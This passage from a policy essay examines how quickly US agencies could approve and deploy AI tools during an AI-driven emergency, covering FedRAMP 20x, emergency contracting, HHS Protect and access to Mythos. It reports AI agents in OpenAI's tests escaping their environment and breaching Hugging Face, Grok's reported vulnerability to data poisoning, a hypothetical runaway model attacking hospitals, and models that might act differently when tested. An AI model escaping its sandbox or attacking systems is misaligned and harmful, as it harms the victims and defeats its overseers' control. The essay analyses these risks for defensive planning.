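Some of the first critics of FedRAMP's faster process, 20x, were the firms that vendors pay to assess them. Karen Laughton of Coalfire, in *FedRAMP 20X* (2025), asked how an agency could validate a vendor's automated validation, and who would be to blame after a breach. She also wrote that there had never been a breach under the old process, but the 2023 theft from GCC contradicts this. Coalfire is not neutral, since it earns money from traditional assessments and was one of the assessors on GCC High, but her question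 about validation is a good one.

Schellman, another assessor, warned against diluting the requirements in *FedRAMP at a Crossroads* (2025), two weeks before GSA announced 20x. But Schellman also proposed dropping the need for an agency sponsor and automating more of the work, both of which 20x does. It mostly wanted to keep independent assessors, and 20x has largely kept them. According to FedRAMP, vendors in the first pilot had to get an outside assessor to check their automation. Vendors still choose and pay these firms, but GSA denies that this creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors.

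The shortage of government reviewers is more worrying than the automation. The part of GSA that contains FedRAMP lost 67 percent of its staff between January and October 2025, and the GSA Office of Inspector General warned that services from that part of the agency could get worse. The inspector general did not criticize 20x, and GSA kept FedRAMP as one of its priority programs. Still, by March 2026 FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its smallest in a decade, while it approved products at a record pace. Former employees told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp.

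GSA replies that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write OMB's 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP, objects that the public expects more from the program. The memorandum called for experts who could "analyze and validate the security claims" of vendors.

GSA's answer is adequate only if agencies use the information, and some may not. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found full continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. For two systems, the agencies could not show that they had reviewed the vendor's security reports at all. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave no evidence that it collected or read activity logs for either of its systems. The Department of Transportation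 did everything GAO looked for, and eight systems are too few to represent the whole government.

Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia is one lawmaker who sees the reforms as a chance for better technology and stronger security, according to Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*.

### The warnings about Grok

In a March 2026 letter, Warren objected to one particular model, Grok, and asked why the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to put it on classified systems despite warnings from inside the government. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, she wrote that a classified National Security Agency review had found security concerns with Grok that other models did not raise. People who had reviewed the model for the government also said that it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the information a model relies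 on. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI had reportedly resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought.

Federal officials reached different conclusions about Grok's safety. In 2025 GSA's AI safety team tested Grok 4 and decided it met the agency's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. GSA officials later warned that Grok was too compliant and easy to manipulate, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office had refused to use Grok, partly because its maker had not done enough to find the model's weaknesses by attacking it, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Pentagon responded publicly to the later criticism by saying it looked forward to deploying Grok.

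These findings may conflict because the officials tested different versions or asked different questions. Outsiders cannot tell because the NSA's review is classified. Grok reached the Pentagon's unclassified portal more than eight months after officials first promised it, so the approval was not simply rushed. The key issue is whether anyone used that time to resolve the NSA's concerns. Warren asked the Pentagon whether it had put Grok through the testing it normally requires for products it buys, which is the right question however long approval takes.

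### Current evidence and faster patching

Reformers reply to critics that the old paperwork guaranteed little. In late 2025, FedRAMP tried to alert certified vendors to an emergency directive from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. FedRAMP (2026) reports that its messages systematically failed to get through because vendors, all of which had passed a security review, had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP now requires vendors to receive and answer its messages as a condition of certification.

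FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, warned vendors that are slow to patch, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace," Nextgov reported. He said this on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had caused the Hugging Face breach.

FedRAMP's rules expect vendors to start reducing the risk from the most serious exploitable flaws exposed to the internet within two or four days, depending on the potential harm. FedRAMP says vendors can first block access to the flaw from the internet and do not always have to finish a full repair by the deadline. Vendors under 20x must also check the state of their machines at least every three days. A CISA directive sets separate patching deadlines, which agencies must begin following by December 7, 2026.

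Waterman announced no new enforcement and did not threaten to remove any particular vendor, so the warning may change little by itself. If FedRAMP does enforce it, a small company with a good crisis tool may struggle to comply. That seems acceptable, because a crisis team facing an AI-driven attack could hardly risk using a tool with a known vulnerability.

The reformers are right about problems that change daily, such as unpatched flaws and unprotected accounts, but their automated tests are weaker against problems nobody has written a check for. An automated test of Microsoft's digital escorts would probably have shown that every one was an authorized American who had logged in correctly. A dishonest vendor could also rig the test. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee for allegedly hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors.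 She has pleaded not guilty, and Accenture, which was not charged, says it reported the matter itself.

Automation would improve security most if it freed reviewers to ask who maintains a product and how its parts connect. FedRAMP has about two dozen staff and a long queue of vendors, so it is more likely to use the time saved to approve more products.

### When the tool or its supplier may be compromised

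An emergency caused by AI gives officials further reasons to doubt their tools. Suppose a developer loses control of an unreleased model, which starts attacking hospitals, and the crisis team's tool runs on an earlier model from the same developer. The earlier model might share the flaw that made the new one dangerous. The new model might have stolen the passwords needed to alter the tool. The developer would also have a commercial reason to play down what had happened.

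The team might not know which developer to distrust. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, 2026, but OpenAI did not publicly identify its models as the source until July 21. An official who used ChatGPT to study the breach during those five days would have been relying on the company whose models had caused it.

Testing the tool beforehand would settle some of these doubts:

| Question | What a test can establish | What stays uncertain |
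|---|---|---|
| Is this the model the vendor released? | The files match the vendor's | Whether someone had already tampered with the vendor's own copy |
| Does it merge reports correctly? | Its error rate on old reports with known answers | Its error rate in an attack unlike earlier ones |
| Can hostile text mislead it? | Whether it resists known methods | Whether it resists new ones |
| Will it act against its operators? | How it behaves in simulated emergencies | Whether it would behave differently if it could recognize a test |

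Even if the tool handles 300 test reports without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent, because a tool with that error rate would do the same about one time in 20. At 500 reports a day, that would mean about five errors a day. The calculation also assumes that the real reports resemble the test reports, and an attacker would try to make them different.

The team can reduce how much it has to trust the tool by keeping the original reports where the tool cannot change them and by letting the tool draft text but not send orders. The team can also ask the vendor not to change the model during the emergency, which would keep out a tampered update. That request conflicts with Waterman's demand for fast patching unless the vendor can patch the surrounding software without changing the model.

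A second model from a different developer would help as well. Where the two timelines disagreed, analysts would know which reports to check first. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both models might have relied on the same forged report. If one developer came under suspicion, the team could drop its model and continue with the other, checking more of that model's work by hand.

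## Emergency powers and standby arrangements

In an emergency, officials could legally skip or postpone much of the approval process. They can sign a contract without a full competition, accept a security risk for a few weeks, and share classified information with people who lack clearances. These powers could cut months of paperwork to days. They do much less to speed up connecting data, installing hardware and training staff, and they don't help while senior officials are still deciding whether agencies may use a tool.

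### What a law or a signature can shorten

| Shortcut | What triggers it | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency buying rules | The president declares a disaster, or an agency head finds that the purchase will help with defense against or recovery from an attack, including a cyberattack | Finding the money and authorizing the tool |
| Urgent sole-source contract | Waiting for a full competition would seriously injure the government | A written justification, and a competition later if the need continues |
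| Defense Production Act priority order | The purchase promotes national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure | Installing and running whatever the company delivers |
| Conditional or short-term ATO | An authorizing official accepts the risk | Setting up the tool, and finishing the postponed checks |
| Interim clearance | Early background checks find nothing worrying | The full investigation |

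The emergency buying rules raise the limit for simplified purchases inside the country from $350,000 to $1 million. The crisis team's incident-merging tool costs about $2 million a year, so a three-month subscription would fit. For anything larger, the contracting officer could use an urgent sole-source award and write the justification after signing. Such a contract normally lasts a year at most. The law forbids an agency from using its own failure to plan as the reason for avoiding competition. The agency could reply that the attack created the urgency, but it would have a stronger case if it had tried to prepare.

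The Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to fill government orders before other customers' orders, though the Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them. Priority would help most with a physical shortage, such as a waiting list for AI chips or cloud capacity. The Act is less suited to making an unwilling company supply a special model, because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who refuses its usual terms of sale. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026 but then used other laws, so the dispute did not settle the limits of the Act's powers.

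The authorizing official can approve the tool without a declared emergency. Federal rules set no minimum duration for an authorization to operate (ATO), so the official could approve it for 30 days and only for reports from 20 hospitals, with no live connections and a daily check of the logs. These narrow terms would limit the damage if the approval turned out to be a mistake. But if the vendor had no FedRAMP certification, the agency would have to examine the vendor's security itself, which is hard to do well in a week.

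Interim clearances can take weeks. Executive Order 13526, the main order on classified information since 2009, offers a faster option. It lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearances when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Officials must keep the information disclosed and the number of recipients to a minimum. The crisis team could use this power to show a few classified reports to the vendor's researcher who best understands the model's mistakes, but not to give that researcher a regular job on the classified network.

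When steps run in parallel, shortening one helps only until another becomes the longest. Suppose a contract takes 150 days, the ATO takes 60 days at the same time, and connecting the data and training the staff then takes another 40. The lead time is 190 days. An urgent contract signed in five days cuts it to 100, and a conditional ATO signed in 10 days cuts it to 50. The team still misses the 35-day limit in the earlier example. To meet it, the team would have to shorten the last 40 days by assigning more engineers or connecting fewer hospitals.

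### HHS Protect, built in a hurry

In spring 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had nearly the same job as the crisis team when it needed to know which hospitals were running out of beds and supplies. On March 29, Vice President Mike Pence asked hospitals to report this to an existing system at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On April 10, HHS launched a new platform, HHS Protect, which eventually combined more than 200 datasets, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). HHS may have decided to build the platform before Pence's request, so the 12 days between these dates are only a rough measure of how long it took to launch.

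Collecting complete data took far longer. HHS officials told GAO that more than 80 percent of hospitals were reporting by November, seven months after the launch. The share had risen after September 2, when HHS made reporting a condition of Medicare and Medicaid payments. HHS used the early data to allocate remdesivir, a scarce COVID-19 drug, but federal teams did not begin systematically searching the data for shortages until October.

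Much of the trouble came from ordinary reporting problems that no emergency power over contracts or security would have fixed. HHS launched the platform without a document defining the terms, so hospitals could count intensive-care beds in different ways. Officials in one state said that 80 percent of hospitals' questions to them were about definitions. Some small hospitals had nobody to file reports on weekends, and many hospitals had to type in figures by hand because their own systems recorded them differently.

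The results were useful but uneven. By June 2021, the teams had flagged about 2,600 possible shortages. States resolved about 1,500 of them, and about 100 needed federal staff or supplies. One state's officials said their shortages were over by the time HHS called. *HHS COVID-19 data often diverges with state data*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that an investigation by the journal *Science* found a day when HHS Protect showed 71 percent of one state's hospital beds full while another federal system showed 91 percent. A crisis team relying on the lower figure might have sent help elsewhere.

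HHS also launched the platform before finishing basic security work. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *HHS Did Not Ensure Foundational Cybersecurity Controls Were in Place* (2023) found that the department had not completed a risk assessment, a security plan or a plan for outages. The inspector general had withdrawn an earlier version of the audit because of errors about a contractor's reporting portal, but kept these findings. In the audit's summary, which mentions no break-in, the inspector general criticized HHS for relying on the platform for pandemic decisions without knowing how easily it might fail.

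HHS has since written guidance for an Emergency Response Authorization, which seems the right way to speed up authorization. Staff must install and test a minimum set of critical protections before launch, then finish the rest by a fixed deadline. The deadline matters because people easily forget postponed work once a system is running. The HHS Office of Inspector General's page on the audit lists one recommendation as closed in May 2025 without being implemented. By then HHS had moved the platform to CDC.

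HHS Protect also shows how officials may work around a slow rule. The White House wanted CDC to add questions about remdesivir to its older system within four days, but CDC said it needed longer to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act. In July HHS stopped accepting hospital capacity data through CDC's system and asked the questions through HHS Protect instead. It did so partly because of this delay and partly because CDC's data was incomplete. Hospitals had to change systems mid-pandemic, although several groups told GAO they trusted the quality of CDC's data more.

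### Access to Mythos in 2026

HHS wanted its new platform, but when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the government could not agree on which agencies should use it.

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was not among them, although the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model and Anthropic had briefed CISA. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff by then, but Axios could not establish whether this had slowed the agency's efforts to get access.

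| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic begins giving selected organizations access to Mythos Preview |
| April 21 | Axios reports that CISA has no access |
| About June 10 | CISA gets full access to Mythos Preview |
| Mid-June | New export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| June 19 | Some NSA analysts learn that they will lose Mythos 5 |
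| Late June | Anthropic gets permission to restore Mythos for selected organizations |
| July 6 | Sources say that CISA is using Mythos to scan government software |

CISA waited about nine weeks for access to the model, and about three months passed before anyone reported that CISA was using it. Security reviews and contracts do not seem to have been the main cause of the delay. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) quotes a source who said agencies' technology chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked" and faced a general ban on dealing further with Anthropic. Other sources complained that the White House cyber office had told them nothing. These sources were anonymous and frustrated, and another source said the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases.

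The White House had reason to be cautious because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and Mythos could do great harm in the wrong hands. In April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the label, according to Government Executive's *White House is drafting plans to permit federal Anthropic use* (2026). CDO Magazine, citing Bloomberg, reported that around the same time Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told agencies that safeguards were in development but gave no date. An urgent sole-source contract would not have helped a technology chief whose superiors had not yet decided whether to allow the model.

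President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help agencies, states and critical infrastructure operators get frontier models where appropriate. CISA itself got access to Mythos Preview about eight days after the order, though nobody has shown that the order caused this. The White House had not yet told CISA how it might use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

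Agencies could also lose access to a model suddenly. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites an official who said the NSA's red teams, who attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos because their authority came through Anthropic's early-access program. The administration had restricted the model for national security reasons, which cut off some of the people using it for defense. The same could happen in a fast AI emergency if officials shut down a dangerous model that a crisis tool depends on. An agency can prepare by securing its own right to use a model and asking in advance for an exemption from such restrictions, or by keeping a second model ready.

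Once an agency has access to a model, it still has to fix the flaws the model finds. By July CISA's scans had found a large number of flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters story, though Reuters could not establish how serious they were. Staff have to confirm each flaw, decide which ones are urgent and repair them without breaking the software. An agency short of engineers may not be able to do this as fast as the model finds new flaws.

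### Preparing before the emergency

Vaintrob doubts that government will adopt AI steadily, so she also proposes that people outside government prepare for a late rush to adopt it. Experts could form standby teams ready to join agencies on short notice. Developers could build tools that agencies could deploy quickly, and write procedures for adding AI to government systems as safely as possible in the time available. Others could keep testing the leading products so that officials buying in a hurry would know which ones to avoid.

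One reader of her essay objected that officials adopting an outside tool during the crisis would still need to get several levels of approval, buy the tool and train staff, which might take as long as building something themselves. The objection is mostly right about a tool that nobody in government has worked with. Having the tool ready saves the time needed to build and test it, but approval, purchase and training can still take an agency months.

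The objection is weaker where the agency has completed some of those steps itself:

| Arrangement | What the agency can finish beforehand | What remains in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made outside tool | Nothing, unless the agency takes part | Contract, ATO, data and training |
| Pre-negotiated contract | Price and terms | ATO, data and training |
| Pre-authorized platform | Contract, and an ATO for stated data and uses | New data connections, and tests on the new task |
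| Standby experts | Appointment, vetting and accounts | Learning the details of the emergency |
| Exercises | Practice, and finding missing permissions | Anything the exercise left out |

Using a pre-authorized platform is the best answer to the objection. Kelley reported, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already certified. An agency could go further by building the incident-merging tool's connections to hospitals now and getting an ATO that limits the tool to emergencies and exercises. If the attack came, the team would mostly need to switch the tool on. In the meantime, the agency would have to pay for upkeep, since passwords expire, hospitals replace their software and vendors update their models. It would also have to keep renewing the authorization so that it didn't lapse.

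Pre-negotiated contracts help less, because the urgent contracting powers already let agencies sign contracts quickly. Their main advantage is better terms, since a contracting officer has little time in an emergency to bargain over data rights or who pays for a surge in use. An agency that signs a contract in five days could easily repeat FEMA's mistake over data rights.

A standby team needs a legal way to bring outside experts into government. Vaintrob suggests the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits. The Act does not cover ordinary companies, where many of the relevant engineers work, and people must generally have worked for their home organization for at least 90 days. An agency could instead appoint a company's engineer as a temporary federal employee, but conflict-of-interest law would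 restrict the engineer's role in decisions affecting the company. Agencies should settle these matters in advance and choose some members who already have clearances, because the team would be of little use if none of its members could log in to government systems.

Exercises are the cheapest way to find such gaps. An agency could give its crisis team 200 old hospital reports on a Saturday morning and measure how long the team takes to produce a correct timeline with the real tool. It could also request a conditional ATO while the usual official is on leave, to find out whether a deputy has the power to sign. The chief AI officer needs a separate test because only that officer can waive OMB's rules for high-impact AI. A paper exercise where participants assume the tool works would miss most of these problems.

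Officials can also prepare by studying new models early. The June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to the most capable cyber models up to 30 days before their developers planned to release them to other trusted partners. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a senior official at the NSA, which has a key role in this program, wants access to "all" models. With early access, officials could learn about new kinds of attack and find out which models suit their work. But companies can refuse to take part, and NSA testing of a model does not make it available to CISA or a hospital.

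### Tools that companies run themselves

A company could avoid much of the delay by keeping the tool on its own computers and sending officials the results. It might collect news reports and public outage notices, merge them into a timeline and email the crisis team an update every hour. The agency would not have to install anything or load its own data into the company's service. If the company offered the work free, the agency's lawyers would need to check the general ban on voluntary services to government, which has an exception for emergencies that threaten life or property.

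Agencies already get some help from powerful models without running them. According to Washington Technology, some technology chiefs who were waiting for Mythos asked companies to report flaws to them quickly so that they could speed up repairs. The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse for companies and the government to coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs.

But the agency could not send the company intelligence about the attackers, confidential reports from other agencies or any classified information without getting the approvals that the arrangement was meant to avoid. Hospitals could send their reports directly to the company, subject to privacy law and their own contracts, but the agency might still have its security duties. During the pandemic a contractor collected hospital data through its own cloud service and gave HHS access to it. The HHS Office of Inspector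 General still held HHS responsible for completing the FedRAMP work before using the data.

The missing data matters more for some jobs than for others. A company doesn't need government information to find a flaw in a commercial product that agencies use, but it cannot search code that only the government holds, which is why CISA needed its own access to Mythos. A timeline built from public reports might show which hospitals had closed their emergency rooms, but probably not which ones the attackers had breached undetected.

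## How much time a fast AI emergency would leave

With a week's warning, a crisis team could use only the AI tools it already had or had nearly finished acquiring. With a year's warning, it could get almost anything except a new classified system from a vendor that had never done classified work. Nobody knows which is more realistic. In two well-documented incidents of 2026, defenders had hours or days to act once they recognized the danger, although signs of trouble had appeared weeks or even years earlier.

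### The timing condition

A tool arrives in time if this condition holds:

*time saved by preparing + warning time ≥ lead time*

If a tool takes 190 days to get and officials have 60 days of warning, the agency must already have cut at least 130 days from the process by preparing. It must have cut more than that if officials need some of the 60 days to decide on the tool and get results from it.

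Preparation saves time only if it shortens the longest chain of steps. The earlier example had a 150-day contract, a 60-day authorization to operate (ATO) alongside it, and then 40 days of data work and training:

*lead time = the longer of contract and ATO + data and training = 150 + 40 = 190 days*

An agency that finished the ATO beforehand would save no time, because it would still have to wait 150 days for the contract. Signing the contract beforehand instead would cut the lead time to 100 days. That would save 90 days rather than 150, because the ATO would then be the longer step. Finishing both beforehand would cut the lead time to 40 days.

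Average times are also misleading when steps run in parallel, because the team has to wait for the slower one. Suppose the contract and the ATO each have an even chance of taking 60 or 100 days, independently of each other. Each takes 80 days on average, but both finish in 60 days only a quarter of the time, so the average wait is 90 days.

### The Hugging Face breach

There is a detailed timeline of an AI attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that autonomous AI agents ran from start to finish. The company did not yet know who had made the agents. OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that they ran on its models and had been trying to solve a cybersecurity test.

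This was the autonomous attack that Kelley mentioned when GPT-5.6 reached federal agencies. Most of the damage was done by an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the agencies did not get that model. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and it ran without the full safeguards of the version OpenAI sells.

The first warning signs came weeks before the Hugging Face breach. By May 26, agents in OpenAI's test environment had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded a service inside the test environment. After finding that the agents had compromised the service, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging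 Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

On Saturday, July 11, an agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion early the next week and announced it on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own tests until July 20. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already revoked because the attacker had used them.

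OpenAI had 14 days of warning, from the alert of June 27 to the first command on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had at most a few hours, on a weekend. The public learned of the breach three days after the main intrusion ended, and there is no public evidence that federal officials knew earlier. If they did not, a federal crisis team would have had no warning.

OpenAI responded quickly after it recognized the problem. It began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after a new alert on July 19, though it did not shut down all use of the research model until July 25. Most of the delay came earlier, when people had the evidence but did not see what it meant. Government agencies can make the same mistake. Nextgov reported in July 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security twice dismissed an intrusion into its network as a false positive before confirming a breach.

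### The PHP flaws

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used across the web, became public in October 2026. Together known as PHP2Shell, they let an attacker run commands on a vulnerable web server without logging in. AI helped find the flaws but may not have carried out the attacks that followed, so this case mainly shows how fast defenders can respond.

A small team of PHP maintainers knew about a bug behind the exploit two years earlier, according to Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out on October 21, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) that mass activity began shortly after the fixes.

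On October 21, CISA told organizations to install fixes for PHP flaws immediately, although it had not yet seen any attacks (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). On October 26, it listed the flaws as exploited and gave civilian agencies until October 29 to fix them (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).

The danger appeared more slowly than many people had feared. Two security companies announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims, though several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by October 25. Jones (2026) reported confirmation two days later in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*. But Greig noted that CISA also counts failed attempts as exploitation, so its listing alone did not prove that anyone had broken in. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security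 field had overreacted.

If a crisis team treats every alarm as an emergency, false alarms may lead its leaders to stop listening, but waiting for proof uses up warning time. CISA took five days to go from its first notice to its order, which would be most of a week's warning. The team can start with steps that are easy to reverse, such as opening accounts and requesting a conditional ATO, while others check whether the danger is real.

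The PHP case also shows that the obstacle can be ordinary. InfoQ reported that when the fixes came out, system operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm that they had installed it. A week later it was still unclear how many federal systems used PHP. An accurate list of an agency's software would have helped to find them. An AI tool with access to the agency's networks could have helped as much, but only if the agency had approved and connected it beforehand.

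The intervals in these incidents range from minutes to years. The table also includes a flaw in WordPress, software for building websites, from UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026):

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| WordPress fix to first attacks | About 90 minutes |
| OpenAI's July 19 alert to the start of its shutdown of the tests | About 5.5 hours |
| First command on Hugging Face's servers to administrator access | Under 13 hours |
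| First recorded PHP attack attempt to the fixes | 4 days |
| CISA's first PHP notice to the deadline for agencies | 8 days |
| OpenAI's June 27 alert to the first command on Hugging Face's servers | 14 days |
| PHP maintainers' first knowledge of a bug to the fixes | About 2 years |

Each of these times is for a single flaw or break-in, but a fast AI emergency could involve many. If attackers spent three months attacking the country's hospitals one after another, a tool that arrived after a month would be too late for the first hospitals but could still help protect the rest.

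### How fast AI progress could become

These incidents took place at the pace of AI progress in 2026. Some researchers expect progress to become much faster once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, because of a feedback loop. The systems would find ways to get more out of the same chips, so their company could run more systems, or better ones, and make the next discovery sooner.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of AI software efficiency takes less time than the last if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, and more time if it less than doubles efficiency.

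In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how fast AI would progress once it could fully automate AI research. Their model includes improvements in software but not additional chips. They gave about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than 10 years of progress would happen in that time. These estimates depend on their judgments about the initial speedup, the difficulty of finding new ideas and the limits of software, none of which anyone can yet measure well.

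*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop in a fictional scenario. An AI system becomes better than the best human programmers in early 2027, and superintelligent AI follows around the end of that year. In late 2026, the Pentagon begins to contract directly with the leading AI company, but bureaucracy and procurement slow the work. Because the scenario is fictional, it isn't evidence about real lead times, though ChatGPT's long wait to join GenAI.mil fits the delay it describes well.

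The authors did not treat 2027 as certain, and they have changed their forecasts since. Their December 2025 model put the full automation of coding several years later than their first model had, but in spring 2026 they moved their estimates earlier.

Skeptics reply that AI research also needs experiments, which require chips, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this objection with data from four AI companies. One version of their analysis suggested that more researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing power. Another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, suggested that they hardly could, so the objection is serious but unproven.

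Even the fastest of these estimates does not determine how much warning officials would get. Officials could see very fast progress coming if AI companies told the government when their systems began to do most of their research. An emergency could also come without warning while progress is slow, as when an unreleased model attacks another company over a weekend. In *AI 2027*, the company's researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them, and the public learns of this about a month later from a leaked memo. A rule requiring the company to report such signs would have given the public more warning without slowing the research.

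Faster progress would still make preparation harder. By summer, many models might be able to carry out an attack that none could in spring, and a tool that an agency had approved would be out of date sooner.

Intelligence analysts distinguish strategic warning, knowing that a kind of attack has become likely, from tactical warning, knowing that a particular attack is coming. An agency that acts on strategic warning can start much earlier. The news from Hugging Face on July 16 was a strategic warning to every agency. An agency that ordered a tool that day could have been using it for six weeks by December 5, 142 days later, if the lead time was 100 days, but would still have been waiting for it if the lead time was 190 days.

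### The crisis team's tool in three cases

The lead times from real cases make it possible to estimate how much preparation the crisis team would need. The estimates below are rough, because each relies on one or two cases and some assumptions:

| What the team wants | Fast lead time | Slow lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A new model in an authorized service | 5 days, to test the model on old reports | 32 days: the 27 that GPT-5.6 took to reach civilian agencies, plus 5 for testing |
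| A new product on a sensitive unclassified network | 50 days: 10 for an emergency contract and conditional ATO, plus 40 for data and training | 243 days: the 203 that ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil, plus the same 40 |
| A new classified system | 135 days, the likely upper limit for Maven's change of models, with vendors that already held Pentagon agreements | 608 days: about 548 for company vetting, as with Anthropic, plus 60 to install the system and train staff |

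The 5, 40 and 60 days for testing, data and training are assumptions, and so are the 10 days for emergency approval. Suppose also that officials take one day to decide on the tool and need two days of use before it changes what they do. Warning times of one week, three months and one year then leave 4, 87 and 362 days for the lead time. The team would have to save this many days by preparing beforehand:

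| What the team wants | One week of warning | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model in an authorized service | 1 to 28 days | None | None |
| A new product on a sensitive unclassified network | 46 to 239 days | None to 156 days | None |
| A new classified system | 131 to 604 days | 48 to 521 days | None to 246 days |

A week's warning would be too short to deploy a new product, even if the contract and the ATO took no time, because the team would still need 40 days to connect the data and train the staff. The team could probably switch to a new model in a service it already used if the vendor had already added the model and the team had its test reports ready.

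Approvals make the most difference when the government needs a new product and has three months of warning. The product arrives in time if officials use their emergency powers, and about five months late if they don't. Officials would not have to decide unusually fast. If they took 10 days to decide and needed 15 to get results, as in the earlier example, 65 days would remain to cover a lead time of 50 days.

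With a year's warning, the government would get the first two kinds of tool even by the slow route. It still might not get a classified system in time, because a vendor without a company clearance could spend the whole year trying to get one. The Pentagon can avoid most of that wait by choosing vendors that already have clearances, but the best tool may come from a vendor without one.

### How far an older model falls behind

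A tool that arrives in time may still run on an old model. The research group METR measures AI capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model succeeds at about half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months.

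If capability keeps doubling at a steady rate, an older model's share of the newest model's capability is:

*share = 2^(−age of the model ÷ doubling time)*

For a model 12 months old and a doubling time of 4.3 months, the exponent is about −2.8 and the share is about 14 percent. The last column below shows what would happen if progress became three times as fast, roughly the speedup to which Davidson and Houlden gave a 60 percent chance:

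| Age of the model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Three times faster than that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 85% | 62% |
| 3 months | 74% | 62% | 23% |
| 7 months | 50% | 32% | 3% |
| 12 months | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

If the newest model could do tasks that take a person 16 hours, a year-old model in the middle column could do tasks that take a little over two hours. The older model's tasks would be about 14 percent as long, but this ratio doesn't measure its relative usefulness, because both models could probably do many short tasks, such as extracting the number of free beds from a hospital report, which takes a person a minute. METR also measures these task lengths mostly on software work and at a 50 percent success rate, whereas a crisis team would want a tool that succeeds far more often.

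If an approval covers a product rather than one version of it, a vendor that waits seven months for access to a network may still be able to install its newest model then. But if each new model needs months of testing, as on some classified networks, the agency's staff will always be using an old one.

### When an older tool would still help, and when none would

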